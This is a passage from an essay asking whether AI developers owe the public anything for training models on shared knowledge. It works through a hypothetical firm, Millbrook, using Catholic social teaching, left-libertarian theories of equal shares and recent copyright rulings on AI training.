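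He doesn't define data, and the passage may not be mainly about books and web pages. The preceding sentences concern small groups that can shape what people read and buy and how they vote. In paragraph 178 his examples are health records and genetic maps, and he wants individuals to decide how data about them is used, by whom and for whose benefit. That suits a patient's file, but applied to a training corpus it would give each of a billion writers a veto, which is the unworkable form of joint ownership. The term "cultural goods" in paragraph 65 better describes novels and encyclopaedias.

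He claims less about models than about data. His general principle covers algorithms and infrastructure, which presumably include models and data centres, but he describes only data as the work of many contributors. In paragraph 109 he asks for universal access to the technologies and to the education people need to use them, and he questions the distribution of power that determines who can train models. In his main discussion of AI, paragraphs 97 to 111, he does not say that a model belongs to the people whose data went into it, or that a developer must publish the weights or pay contributors.

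### Whether the origin adds anything

Aquinas's duty to share surplus binds every owner. A baker owes his surplus bread to the poor no matter who grew the wheat, and Millbrook would owe its surplus even if its own employees had written all of its training text. Leo XIV's demand for universal access would also apply in that case, since it is based on what people need and on how few companies hold the technology. On this reading, Catholic teaching gives developers a duty, but not because their models are trained on common knowledge.

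Paragraph 108 is the best reply. A defender could argue from it that a few people should not control the data because many people produced it, and that a few should not control the model either, because a model is the most useful form the data can take. This argument does depend on the data's origin, since it would fail if Millbrook had written all its own text. It would still hold if Millbrook had bought the text, because Leo XIV objects to treating data as something to be sold off at all. Paying Reddit would therefore settle only Reddit's complaint.

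The argument would also go beyond Aquinas, who gives a claim to people in need, by giving one to contributors even if they are comfortable. The retired engineer who answered strangers' questions about boilers would have some say over how companies manage the answers. The argument would also affect how a company should meet its duty. Under common use, Millbrook could meet its whole duty by paying for wells and vaccines, which many poor people need more than a chatbot. If the duty comes from shared data, Millbrook has a reason to meet it by providing access to what the data made possible.

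The argument is weakest where it moves from the data to the model. In 1931 Pius XI wrote that work which gives a thing "a new form or increase" gives the worker a title to the result, and Millbrook's engineers gave the data a new form. A defender of the argument can answer that a title gives the owner the right to manage a thing but leaves its use open to others. That is correct, but it only restates the general duty of owners, which doesn't depend on where the model came from.

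Griffiths (2013), in *The Natural Right To Property and the Impossibility of Owning the Intangible*, may help bridge the gap. He draws on Augustine, who held that things the mind can know, such as numbers and their relations, are public by nature, while physical things can be private. On this view, nobody can really keep something knowable private. If the patterns that Millbrook's model learned are knowable in this sense, Millbrook owns its disks but not the patterns, and Larkfield would do no wrong by working them out from the model's answers. But the argument doesn't oblige Millbrook to hand over a disk, and Griffiths finds the tradition ambivalent and warns against deriving a single policy from it.

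Paragraph 108 most securely supports shared management of the data. Millbrook might give a cleaned copy of the public pages it collected to an archive that universities can use, or let outsiders inspect what it gathered. Both would burden Millbrook, since cleaning data is skilled work and rivals could use the archive too, but neither would give the public a claim on the model.

### Catholic defenders of property

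*The Universal Destination of Goods and Private Property* (Rhonheimer, 2021), written before the encyclical, disputes the view of property that Leo XIV inherited from Francis. Rhonheimer argues that Ambrose condemned the rich in an economy where people got rich mostly at others' expense. In a modern economy, he says, people get rich by producing things that others want, so private property is the means by which the world's goods reach everyone. He adds that theologians called private property a "secondary" natural right to explain how it arose, not to rank it below the rights of the community. In his account, the popes from Leo XIII to Benedict XVI held this view, except for a period in the 1960s.

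This objection is serious in Millbrook's case. Nobody had the model before Millbrook built it, and private ownership is a large part of why anyone funded it. If a duty to share stopped companies from building models, there would be no new models to share.

But Rhonheimer plays down what Aquinas wrote. He says the principle that God made the world's goods for everyone is "not mentioned anywhere" in Aquinas's account of property, and he lets need override property claims only in emergencies. In article 7, however, Aquinas says that providence ordained material things to relieve human needs, and he infers that people owe their surplus to the support of the poor. An emergency matters only to whether a poor person may take what he needs from someone else's property. Rhonheimer's general argument for private ownership also doesn't justify what each owner does. Private ownership may be good for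 everyone on the whole even if a particular company charges prices that shut out the people who would gain most.

In *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, accepts the pope's moral aims but objects to the means. He expects surveillance, favouritism and delay if governments allocate data as a common good. He also expects complicated rules to favour large firms, which can afford lawyers, over start-ups, universities and churches. He thinks the poor have the most to gain from cheap tutoring, translation and medical help, and the steep fall in the cost of AI gives his argument some support.

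His warning about data applies to only one way of sharing it. He gives no example of a shared archive failing in the way he predicts, and Wikipedia's volunteers have managed a very large one for 25 years without a government allocating anything. His concern about rules for AI companies in general is better supported, because compliance costs do fall hardest on small firms.

### Readers who don't share the theology

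The argument rests on a premise stated in Comment's *All Things Come from Thee*, that God's gift of the world comes before private property and limits it. Someone who doesn't believe that has no reason yet to think Millbrook's surplus is already due to the poor.

Part of Aquinas's case for private management doesn't depend on God. He defends it because it makes people careful, orderly and peaceful. If societies protect property for these reasons, they may attach conditions where the protection doesn't serve people well. This applies to trade secrets too, since trade secret law is also a human arrangement. The argument permits legislators to make Millbrook share, but it doesn't show that Millbrook owes anything before they act. Followers of Locke will reject it, because they think labour creates property without anyone's agreement.

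Risse, whose theory of collectively generated patterns has no religious premises, wrote a commentary welcoming the encyclical. He says that he and the pope reach the same practical conclusion about data from very different starting points, and that this agreement should count in its favor. It should count a little, but it doesn't explain why making something together would mean owning it, which his own theory also leaves unexplained. Risse also complains that Leo XIV says too little about institutions. Leo XIII endorsed trade unions as an answer to industrial capital, but Leo XIV doesn't say what body would manage data as a common good.

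### Subsidiarity and state ownership

The Catholic principle of *subsidiarity* counts against state ownership, the obvious alternative to letting a few companies control what everyone needs. Under this principle, higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families, local communities and associations can do, but should help them to do it.

People usually invoke the principle against governments. In paragraph 71, Leo XIV applies it to technology companies, which he calls the highest level in the digital world because they set the terms on which everyone else takes part. He asks for independent checks, openness about algorithms, fair access to data and a way for people to appeal.

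Suppose a Swahili teachers' association finds that Millbrook's model keeps marking correct coastal expressions as mistakes. The teachers can now write to a help desk in another country, and if a government owned Millbrook, they could write to a ministry, quite possibly also abroad. Under subsidiarity, they would correct the model for their own schools, using tools from Millbrook or the government. Leo XIV wants states to write fair rules that give such groups a voice, and to step in when necessary without permanently replacing them. In *Pope Leo's Message in Magnifica Humanitas*, Richards applies the same principle to regulators and expects centralised global regulation of AI to become a tool of the powerful.

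The principle allows some public ownership. Pius XI accepted in 1931 that the state may reserve for itself certain kinds of property that carry too much power to leave in private hands. Rhonheimer objects to writers who treat this passage as defining property's social function, and he is right that it describes an exception. A frontier developer might one day fall under that exception, but because of its power, not its training data.

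Catholic teaching also offers an alternative to ownership by the ministry or a small group of shareholders, which is to spread ownership widely. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII urged policies that would help as many people as possible own property. The Berggruen Institute presented a version of this idea updated for AI at a Vatican academy in 2025, and a critic in Catholic World Report faults Leo XIV for leaving the idea out. Spreading shares in AI companies among millions of people fits subsidiarity better than a state monopoly does. But it would do little for the Swahili teachers, because a shareholder with one vote in a hundred million can't change how a model marks an essay.

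### Prices, access and control

Millbrook may charge under the principle of common use. John Paul II accepted bargained prices for ordinary goods but objected to making profit the only rule for essentials. So an advertising agency can pay the full price, a poor clinic should pay no more than Millbrook's cost, and the nurse treating the snakebitten farmer should pay nothing if she can't afford that.

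This need not be expensive. Suppose an answer costs Millbrook a fifth of a cent to produce and sells for two cents. A clinic that asks 50,000 questions a year would pay $1,000 at full price and $100 at cost. Serving 10,000 such clinics at cost would reduce Millbrook's profit by at most $9 million a year, less than 1% of the $1 billion it pays to shareholders.

A cheap account is useless to someone who has no electricity or can't read, and of little use if the model handles her language badly, which is why Leo XIV couples access to the technology with education. If an open-weight model would serve the clinic just as well, the clinic has no urgent claim on Millbrook in particular. Millbrook would still owe its surplus to people in need, and could spend it on something they lack more.

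Aquinas gives the poor no control over property, because he leaves its management to the owner. The case for a voice comes from subsidiarity and paragraph 108, and it extends to checks on the company, a route of appeal and a part in managing shared data. It doesn't require Millbrook to publish its current weights or give up its shares. The teaching also doesn't entitle each person to a fixed portion of Millbrook's earnings. The Acton Institute explains in an essay on patents that the universal destination of goods does not mean that human beings began as joint owners of the world with equal shares.

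## Apply the left-libertarian claim to equal shares

Left-libertarians begin with the claim that everyone is entitled to an equal share of resources, at least those that nobody made. On this view, if Millbrook holds more than its share of something that belongs to everyone, it could owe money to people it has never harmed, including people who are not in need.

### Paine's ground rent

In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the 1790s, Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farmers had since made it about ten times more valuable, and Paine thought the increase was rightly theirs. But the improvements couldn't be separated from the land, so farmers had ended up owning both. He wanted them to keep their fields and pay the community a "ground-rent" for the land's unimproved value. If a field would be worth £10 wild and is worth £100 farmed,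 the farmer keeps the £90 increase and owes rent on the £10.

Paine proposed collecting the rent as a tenth of what people left when they died, with a higher rate for distant heirs. Everyone would receive £15 at twenty-one and £10 a year from fifty. Working from the prime minister's estimate of England's wealth, he calculated that the fund would take in about £5.7 million a year and pay out about £5.35 million. The rich would get the money too, because it was compensation for a lost inheritance, not charity.

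Paine would probably not have accepted that Millbrook owes rent on its corpus. The comparison with land is appealing, because if the corpus is the wild land and the model is the ploughed field, Millbrook could own its model outright and still owe that rent. But Paine counted earth, air and water as natural property and everything people invent as artificial property. He thought equality in artificial property was impossible because people do not all contribute in the same proportion.

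Paine did propose a charge on artificial property, but for a different reason. He argued that a man alone on an island can't get rich, so whatever anyone accumulates beyond what his own hands produce comes from living in society, and he owes part of it back. This argument plainly applies to Millbrook, but it also applied to every brewery in Paine's England.

### What counts as an equal share

The philosophers Hillel Steiner, Michael Otsuka and Peter Vallentyne have developed Paine's idea. They agree that a person needs nobody's permission to take natural resources, but must pay others if he takes more than his share. This payment is larger than the one Nozick required, which only had to leave others no worse off.

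Suppose a hundred villagers each gather $5 worth of firewood a year from a wood. One wants to fence it off and build a hotel, and the right to the wood would fetch $20,000 a year at auction. Under Nozick's condition, he pays the other ninety-nine $5 each, or $495 in all, and keeps the rest of the benefit. Vallentyne, in *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, sees little reason why the first claimant should keep all of that excess. He would charge the hotel owner the auction price of everything beyond an equal share, which comes to $200 for each of the other villagers, or $19,800 in all.

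Left-libertarians disagree about what an equal share is. In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Steiner (2009) takes it to be an equal part of the value of natural resources, as the nineteenth-century economist Henry George did. Otsuka and Vallentyne take it to be enough resources to give each person an equally good opportunity for wellbeing. Suppose three people hold resources worth 90 between them, and one of them, Cora, has an illness and needs 30 more than each of the others to have as good a chance in life.

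| Person | Holds now | Share by equal value | Share by equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Cora | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Steiner would have Ada pay Ben and Cora 10 each, while Otsuka and Vallentyne would have her pay Cora 30 and Ben nothing. Steiner would help some people in Cora's position in another way. He classes the genetic information that parents pass on as a natural resource, because it originally came from creatures that were not persons. Parents of genetically fortunate children would pay for it, and the money would help parents of less fortunate ones.

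Shares also shrink as the population grows. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, imagine ten people dividing resources worth 90, so that each may hold 9. When twenty more people arrive, each share falls to 3, and the original ten must give up the excess or pay for it. Millbrook therefore could not settle its debt with one payment to the people who were alive when it copied the web.

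The claim is also worldwide. Steiner wants owners to pay into an ultimately global fund, with an equal share for everyone. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka explain in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* why left-libertarians rarely limit the claim to one country. A country's territory is itself a natural resource, so its citizens can't use it to exclude other people from the division. If the US government collected Millbrook's rent for Americans alone, it would leave out more than 90% of the people with a claim.

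### Whether inherited knowledge is like land

Calculus is like a river in that nobody alive made it, and nobody earned the luck of being born after Newton and Leibniz. Vallentyne's complaint about the lucky first claimant would apply equally to a company that gained control of calculus and charged for it.

But people did make calculus. Vallentyne and colleagues define natural resources as things that no person has transformed, which excludes even land that someone has cleared for farming. By that definition, no page that Millbrook copied is a natural resource. A living novelist owns herself and her work, so her book belongs to her and not to everyone in equal parts. Steiner does count genes, which are also information, as natural resources, but his reason is that no person made them, which isn't true of any book.

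The works of dead novelists are different. Steiner and Vallentyne argue that dead people have no rights, since they can no longer choose or experience anything, so nobody has a right to leave property by will. Whatever people still own when they die counts as abandoned and joins the natural resources that everyone shares, along with anything else that nobody claims.

This could bring most of human culture into the shared pool, including Euclid's proofs, Darwin's books and the ideas that living people publish without claiming them. Any copyright an author still held would end at her death instead of decades later. This approach is a better basis for a public claim than the fact that a billion people wrote the corpus, because nobody has to work out who wrote what.

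Steiner and Vallentyne admit a large loophole. An owner can transfer property while alive, on terms that take effect at death, and nearly every will could be rewritten that way. A novelist who signs her copyright over to a publisher before she dies leaves none of it in the pool. They don't settle whether the person who receives such a gift should pay for it. The recipient owes nothing if equality covers only natural resources, but may have to pay for getting more than an equal share if it covers everything external that people start life with.

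They also give people credit for adding to the pool. In their view, the knowledge and technology that one generation leaves for everyone may make up for the oil it burned. Millbrook could claim the same credit for research it publishes or an old model whose weights it releases, but hardly for a model it keeps secret.

### When the rent is zero

The biggest difference between land and knowledge is how much a share is worth. People compete for land, so there is a rent to divide. Suppose only Millbrook were allowed to train on the corpus, and the corpus earned it $10 billion a year after all costs, including a normal return to investors. Other companies would bid up to $10 billion a year for that right. Dividing this rent among 8 billion people would give each person $1.25 a year.

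Now suppose four developers can use the same corpus free of charge. Each can make a similar model, so they cut prices to win customers until the price just covers the cost. Nobody would pay for the right to use the corpus, because all four already have it and it gives none of them an advantage. The rent is therefore zero, which makes each person's share of it zero.

The corpus is as useful as before. Some of the $10 billion now goes into training four models instead of one, and the rest goes to customers through lower prices. Those lower prices greatly benefit a bank that asks a million questions a day but do nothing for a farmer with no internet connection. Left-libertarians can't easily object on the farmer's behalf, since he was entitled only to a share of what the corpus would fetch at auction.

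A government could bring back the rent by closing the corpus and auctioning a single licence. The winner would recover the money by charging its customers monopoly prices, and some people would stop using AI because of the cost. Everyone would get $1.25, but only because the government had made a free resource scarce.

### Where the profit comes from

Developers may still earn more than their costs. But if several companies use the same public text, that text can't explain why one can charge more than the others. Millbrook's profit would have to come from something its rivals lack, such as chips, skilled engineers or an early start.

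If chips are scarce, whoever controls the supply can charge more, and much of the gain from AI may go to chip makers instead of Millbrook. Left-libertarians would charge rent for the natural resources involved, such as a data-centre site beside a cheap source of hydroelectric power. Millbrook would owe that rent even if it had trained its model entirely on its own documents.

Charging people for their talent is harder to justify. If only a few engineers know how to train the best models, they can demand very high salaries. Steiner would not tax these salaries because he thinks forcing able people to compensate others for their abilities violates self-ownership. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs would tax part of them. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he treats good jobs as scarce assets, like land, because whoever holds one keeps someone else from having it. If an engineer earns $900,000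 and an equally able applicant would do the work for $300,000, the other $600,000 is a rent on the job. If nobody else could do the work, the money comes from her talent and the argument from scarce jobs doesn't apply.

An early start could give Millbrook a rent on the text itself. Suppose it collected its text for $5 million, and a newcomer would have to pay $50 million today because so many websites have closed or begun to charge. Its early copy gives it an advantage of up to $45 million. This is the clearest left-libertarian claim on Millbrook that depends on where its training text came from. Divided equally, it amounts to about half a cent for each person in the world. The public's share may be even smaller, because some of the money would go to living writers and websites that now charge for their text.

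### Vipra's data rent

Vipra (2025), in *AI automation is enclosure*, applies Paine's argument to AI without relying on profits. Vipra takes AI companies' forecasts at face value and argues that if machines did most intellectual work, people would lose the ability to earn a living with their minds. Vipra regards this ability as a commons that AI companies are enclosing. The villagers whom landowners drove off the commons could look for factory work, but Vipra expects no similar source of jobs this time. AI companies would therefore owe a "data rent" to fund a universal basic income.

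Data serves as a proxy for what people lose. Vipra prefers charging for data rather than computing power because nearly everyone contributes data, while a few firms and countries supply the chips. Companies would pay for each gigabyte they train on, even if competition among four developers eliminated their profits. If each of the four trained on 7 terabytes of text, like the model that Morris and colleagues describe, a government that wanted to give everyone in the world one dollar would have to charge about $286,000 per gigabyte, or $2 billion per developer.

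Since all four would pay, they could pass most of the cost on to their customers. The data rent would then work as a tax on using AI, with the proceeds shared equally. This isn't rent in the economist's sense, though it may well be a good tax, and Vipra calls it closer to a royalty. Developers could also reduce the charge by deleting repeated pages or training on text generated by their own models. Vipra concedes that data would be a poor basis for the charge if developers no longer needed much of it. This weakness matters more now that developers make good use of generated text.

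Vipra leaves open how countries should divide the money. Paine's method doesn't give a clear rate either, and Vipra points out that Paine's tenth was fairly arbitrary. In theory, a data rent should equal what people would have earned from their own minds, minus the value of the free time they gain, but nobody knows how to calculate that for everyone.

Vipra's argument doesn't depend on who wrote the training text. By Vipra's account, AI companies could pay copyright holders and continue enclosing people's capacity to earn. If Millbrook had bought every page, it would owe the same rent. The comparison with land is also loose. A fence stops a villager from grazing his cow, but a model leaves an accountant free to think about tax and reduces what clients will pay her for it. Losing her living may be an excellent reason to give her an income, but that reason is based on the harm to her.

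### Every other business

If the public may charge Millbrook for using inherited knowledge, it may also charge a bakery for using arithmetic and yeast. Some people accept this implication. Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argue in *Unjust Deserts* (2008) that most present wealth comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up, so the people who receive it don't deserve most of it. They draw on the economist Robert Solow, who calculated in 1957 that technical progress accounted for about seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949, and additional capital for the rest. They conclude that society may take back much of this wealth through taxes, mainly on the rich.

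Solow explained growth, as Kaplan did for AI, so his figure doesn't measure how much of anyone's income comes from inherited knowledge. Inherited knowledge is also an awkward basis for taxing the rich in particular. A billionaire and his neighbour inherited the same physics and alphabet, so the inheritance alone can't explain why only one of them is rich.

A defender can reasonably answer that inherited knowledge multiplies differences between people. Suppose one farmer works twice as hard as another. With digging sticks, the harder worker grows 2 tons and the other grows 1 ton. With modern seed and tractors, they grow 100 tons and 50 tons. The gap has widened from 1 ton to 50 tons, and the harder worker can't take credit for all of the increase.

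Van Parijs reaches a similar conclusion about technology. In later work, he and Yannick Vanderborght describe a large part of people's incomes as a gift from nature, past inventors and earlier savers, which is shared very unequally, depending partly on what jobs people get. A basic income would give everyone a fair share of the gift, including someone who would rather surf than work.

On these views, Millbrook owes something because of common knowledge, and so do the bakery and the bank. Suppose a government charges every business 2% of its profit for what it inherited. A bakery that makes $50,000 pays $1,000, and Millbrook, on a profit of $1 billion, pays $20 million. Millbrook pays more because it earns more, and a cement company with the same profit would pay the same amount. So defenders of a general charge can't use it to show that AI developers have a special debt.

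Steiner's view is narrower. He argues that everything people make derives at least partly from natural resources, so the bakery may owe rent on the land under its ovens. But it owes nothing for a bread recipe that anyone can use, since nobody would pay at auction for the right to use it. By the same reasoning, Millbrook owes nothing for the public pages that its rivals can also use.

Breakey (2010), in *Natural Intellectual Property Rights and the Public Domain*, gives libertarians another reason not to charge for ideas. He objects that strong intellectual property rights let creators impose enforceable debts on people who never agreed to them, which conflicts with those people's self-ownership. The same objection applies to debts owed to the public, since a child who learned long division would owe money to everyone else without having agreed to it.

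Neither this objection nor left-libertarianism in general gives Millbrook strong rights over what it makes from the corpus. Vică (2015) argues in *Intellectual Property, Globalization, and Left-Libertarianism* that intellectual property is a derived right, weaker than people's rights over themselves and over the world's resources, and that states should not enforce it strongly where that would undermine those rights.

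### The premise about self-ownership

Paine's critics say that his ground rent could never pay for much, because natural resources contribute little to the value of what people make. *Defending Paine's agrarian justice and the "Ground-rent"* answers that the rent should also cover part of the value of the labour applied to those resources. If that reasoning extended to knowledge, Millbrook would owe part of the value that its engineers added to the corpus. Millbrook's best defence would be that the engineers own themselves and therefore their labour, which they sold to the company.

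Arneson (2010), in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, rejects the premise of full self-ownership as an extreme doctrine. Vallentyne concedes that someone who fully owns himself does no injustice by refusing to press a button that would stop a bomb from killing millions, and that he may sell himself into slavery. Vallentyne replies that refusing to press the button is a moral failing even though it violates nobody's rights, and that every theory has some results that are hard to accept. Most people will find that reply too weak in the bomb case.

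Arneson also thinks that self-ownership and equal shares conflict. Otsuka's rule allows able people fewer resources than others, since they need less for an equally good life. In some circumstances, a strong and healthy woman might have a right to barely enough land to survive on, unless she helped people who were less able. She would own herself but have little freedom. Risse (2004) likewise finds a deep tension between the reasons for equal ownership of the world and the reasons for self-ownership. Vallentyne and colleagues answer that different principles can govern people and natural resources because their moral status is so different. That answer is harder to apply to knowledge, which is not a person but, unlike natural resources, was made by people.

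Millbrook gains nothing if Arneson is right. Vallentyne and colleagues treat the equal claim to natural resources as a separate assumption, so people could reject self-ownership and still claim their shares. Millbrook's engineers and shareholders would lose their strongest argument against a tax on what skilled work earns. Arneson expects left-wing policies to have the best consequences. A government that followed him could tax Millbrook to help people who need the money, and the origin of Millbrook's training text would hardly matter.

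### A payment without a vote

Steiner and Vallentyne distinguish between owning something and having a weaker claim to it. If people own something, nobody else may use it without their consent. If they have only the weaker claim, others may use it without asking but may have to pay. Everyone has the weaker claim to natural resources and to whatever the dead leave in the pool. People with a share in Millbrook's rent therefore couldn't direct its engineers, just as Paine's pensioners couldn't tell a farmer what to plant. They would have no right to the weights either, because those are Millbrook's improvement.

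Joint ownership would give the public a veto but would not support a basic income, according to *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income*. Left-libertarians who reject joint ownership propose regular payments or a single sum. Steiner prefers a single sum at the start of adult life, because each person can then decide how quickly to spend it and what risks to take with it.

Who gets the money also depends on which view of equal shares one accepts. Paine would pay rich and poor alike, and Steiner would give everyone an equal portion. If the rent on Millbrook's early copy of the web is $45 million, each person would get about half a cent, far less than it would cost to send. Vallentyne would give the money to people whose opportunities are worse than equal, and $45 million would give 45,000 of them $1,000 each.

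## Apply copyright, unjust enrichment and fair play

Copyright already gives a novelist a right over her book, so she can object to Millbrook's copying it without relying on a theory of equal shares. That right is narrower than many authors suppose.

### What copyright covers and what it leaves free

Copyright protects *expression*, meaning an author's particular words, notes or images, but not the facts, ideas or style they convey. The American statute, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Part I*, denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The Supreme Court made the same distinction in 1879, in *Baker v. Selden*. Charles Selden had published a book explaining his bookkeeping method, with blank forms for using it. His widow sued a man who sold similar forms, and the Court held that her copyright in the book gave her no monopoly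 on the method. Musicians may likewise borrow a musical style, because a style is an idea, according to *When Copying Isn't Infringement*, an article from the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

Under these rules, authors have no claim to most of what Millbrook's model learned from novels. But Millbrook had to copy the novels to train on them, and authors may forbid copying. Their legal claim therefore concerns the copies Millbrook made and any passage the model can repeat.

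The public as a whole has no such claim. Everyone, including Millbrook, may use facts and ideas without paying. When a copyright expires, anyone may use the work for free, including companies. Ordinary copyright law requires no payment for these uses, but a legislature could decide otherwise, and a few have. Argentina, for example, charges a fee for commercial uses of works whose copyright has expired and spends the money on the arts.

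### American rulings on training

American law permits some unlicensed copying as *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. On purpose, they consider in particular whether the use is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The company had bought and scanned some print books and downloaded millions of others from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. The authors feared a flood of competing books, but Alsup replied that they might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well. The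 parties then settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeal court will review the ruling. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The settlement compensated authors for the piracy, so an author whose book Anthropic had only bought and scanned got nothing.

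Two days after Alsup, Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also found training highly transformative, and held that the thirteen authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They had no evidence of it, so Meta won (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). But he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a child can't produce thousands of competing books. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because generated books could crowd out human ones even without copying their text. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarises the ruling as finding training "usually not fair use" and blames Meta's victory on the plaintiffs' poor lawyering. That is a fair account of Chhabria's opinion, though his remarks about other cases don't bind other judges.

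Suppose a writer of village mysteries sells 10,000 copies a year, then only 6,000 once AI-generated mysteries fill the online shops. None of the generated books copies a sentence from hers. Alsup would treat the 4,000 lost sales as ordinary competition, which copyright does not prevent. Chhabria would count them as market harm if training on books like hers made the new ones possible. His view fits the writer's grievance better, though, as with the forums, a licence would not have stopped her readers from switching.

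The authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 to authorise an appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). Contreras's table of rulings, dated 30 July, lists no early appeal on fair use. The remaining part of the case concerns BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users pass pieces of files to one another. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that the authors accuse Meta of uploading pirated books while it downloaded them. Meta answers that the uploading was an unavoidable part of a fair use, but one of its engineers had written a script to prevent some of the uploading.

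### The first appeal ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first American appeal court to rule on AI training, and it ruled against the developer. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross was a start-up whose search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from some ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. For thousands of those questions, the contractors borrowed from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw service.

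The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not used them fairly. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the reasoning factor by factor. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, because the copies served only to train the program. The judges considered the finished product instead, which helped researchers find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, but using the headnotes was quicker, and the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". The copied headnotes were about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million, but the court treated each as a complete work. Ross had also set out to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

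The judges also found that a market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing", though Thomson Reuters had so far used them only in its own AI products. The court weighed this market alongside direct competition and stressed that Ross's program did not generate text of its own, so Mills goes too far in reading the finding as a rule that training is never fair where a licensing market exists or is emerging.

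Millbrook's model does write, and a chatbot that drafts letters serves a different purpose from most of the pages it learned from. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) finds judges moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Millbrook looks more like Ross when someone asks its chatbot for the day's news instead of reading the newspaper. The court's remark about ease should also worry Millbrook, because a few developers train on carefully chosen, openly licensed text. If their models become good enough, Millbrook will find it harder to argue that it had to copy everything else.

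Writers' groups disagree about the ruling, so it doesn't simply set authors against developers. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. But *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by the writers' group Authors Alliance, argues that the court misapplied the doctrine of *merger*, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. There are few ways to state a point of law accurately in one sentence, so protecting the sentence comes close to protecting the point.

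The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, wrote in his 2025 ruling, "The public has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law" (quoted by Frankfurt Kurnit). Millbrook could say the same of its weights, which are its own reading of the common text. But much of Millbrook's text had owners, unlike the judicial opinions that Thomson Reuters's editors worked from.

More rulings will follow. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American suits in late August. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* reported that the main suits against OpenAI were due for a fair use decision that month. The opinions so far suggest that a developer does best when its product is general and it obtained its copies lawfully.

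### How the developer got in

Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026. Mills reports that they accuse it of copying their sites in breach of the terms of service and of bypassing technical barriers. This complaint would stand even if training were fair use, because it concerns access to the sites.

In *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024), the law professor Desai and the computer scientist Riedl argue that a fair purpose doesn't excuse every way of obtaining a book, so developers may have to pay for access to books. They propose that libraries keep a secure collection on which researchers could train models without receiving the files. For web pages that anyone can open, they think a developer should be free to ignore a robots.txt file or a "do not train" notice, because fair use doesn't require permission. On their view, a site would need a paywall to keep developers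 out.

That rule is clear, and it keeps the web open to university crawlers as well as Millbrook's. But it leaves a writer who wants human readers and no crawlers with no option except to charge the humans. Writers who mostly want credit have a weak position too. American law restricts the removal of information such as an author's name from copies of a work. But on 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to turn this restriction into a broad new source of liability, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

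### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on some of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main complaint about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that the weights neither store nor reproduce the pictures, and the judge later gave Getty permission to appeal. British law allows people to copy works to analyse them by computer, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trained in London without licences would therefore run a legal risk that it avoids by training abroad.

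The European Union's 2019 copyright directive is more favourable to developers. Companies may copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. For web pages, the reservation has to be machine-readable. An author who makes no reservation because they don't know about this rule has no legal complaint about the copying.

OpenAI lost a copyright case in Munich in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs almost word for word when given simple prompts. The court treated the lyrics held in the weights as copies. It ruled that the exception for text and data mining lets a developer copy works to analyse them but not keep them in the model afterwards.

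The London and Munich courts reached different conclusions about whether weights contain copies, but they had different evidence. Both could be right about their own facts, because models store widely copied works more fully than obscure ones. A songwriter whose lyrics millions of fans have pasted online therefore has a better case than an essayist with forty readers, even though Millbrook copied the work of both.

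### What human learners owe

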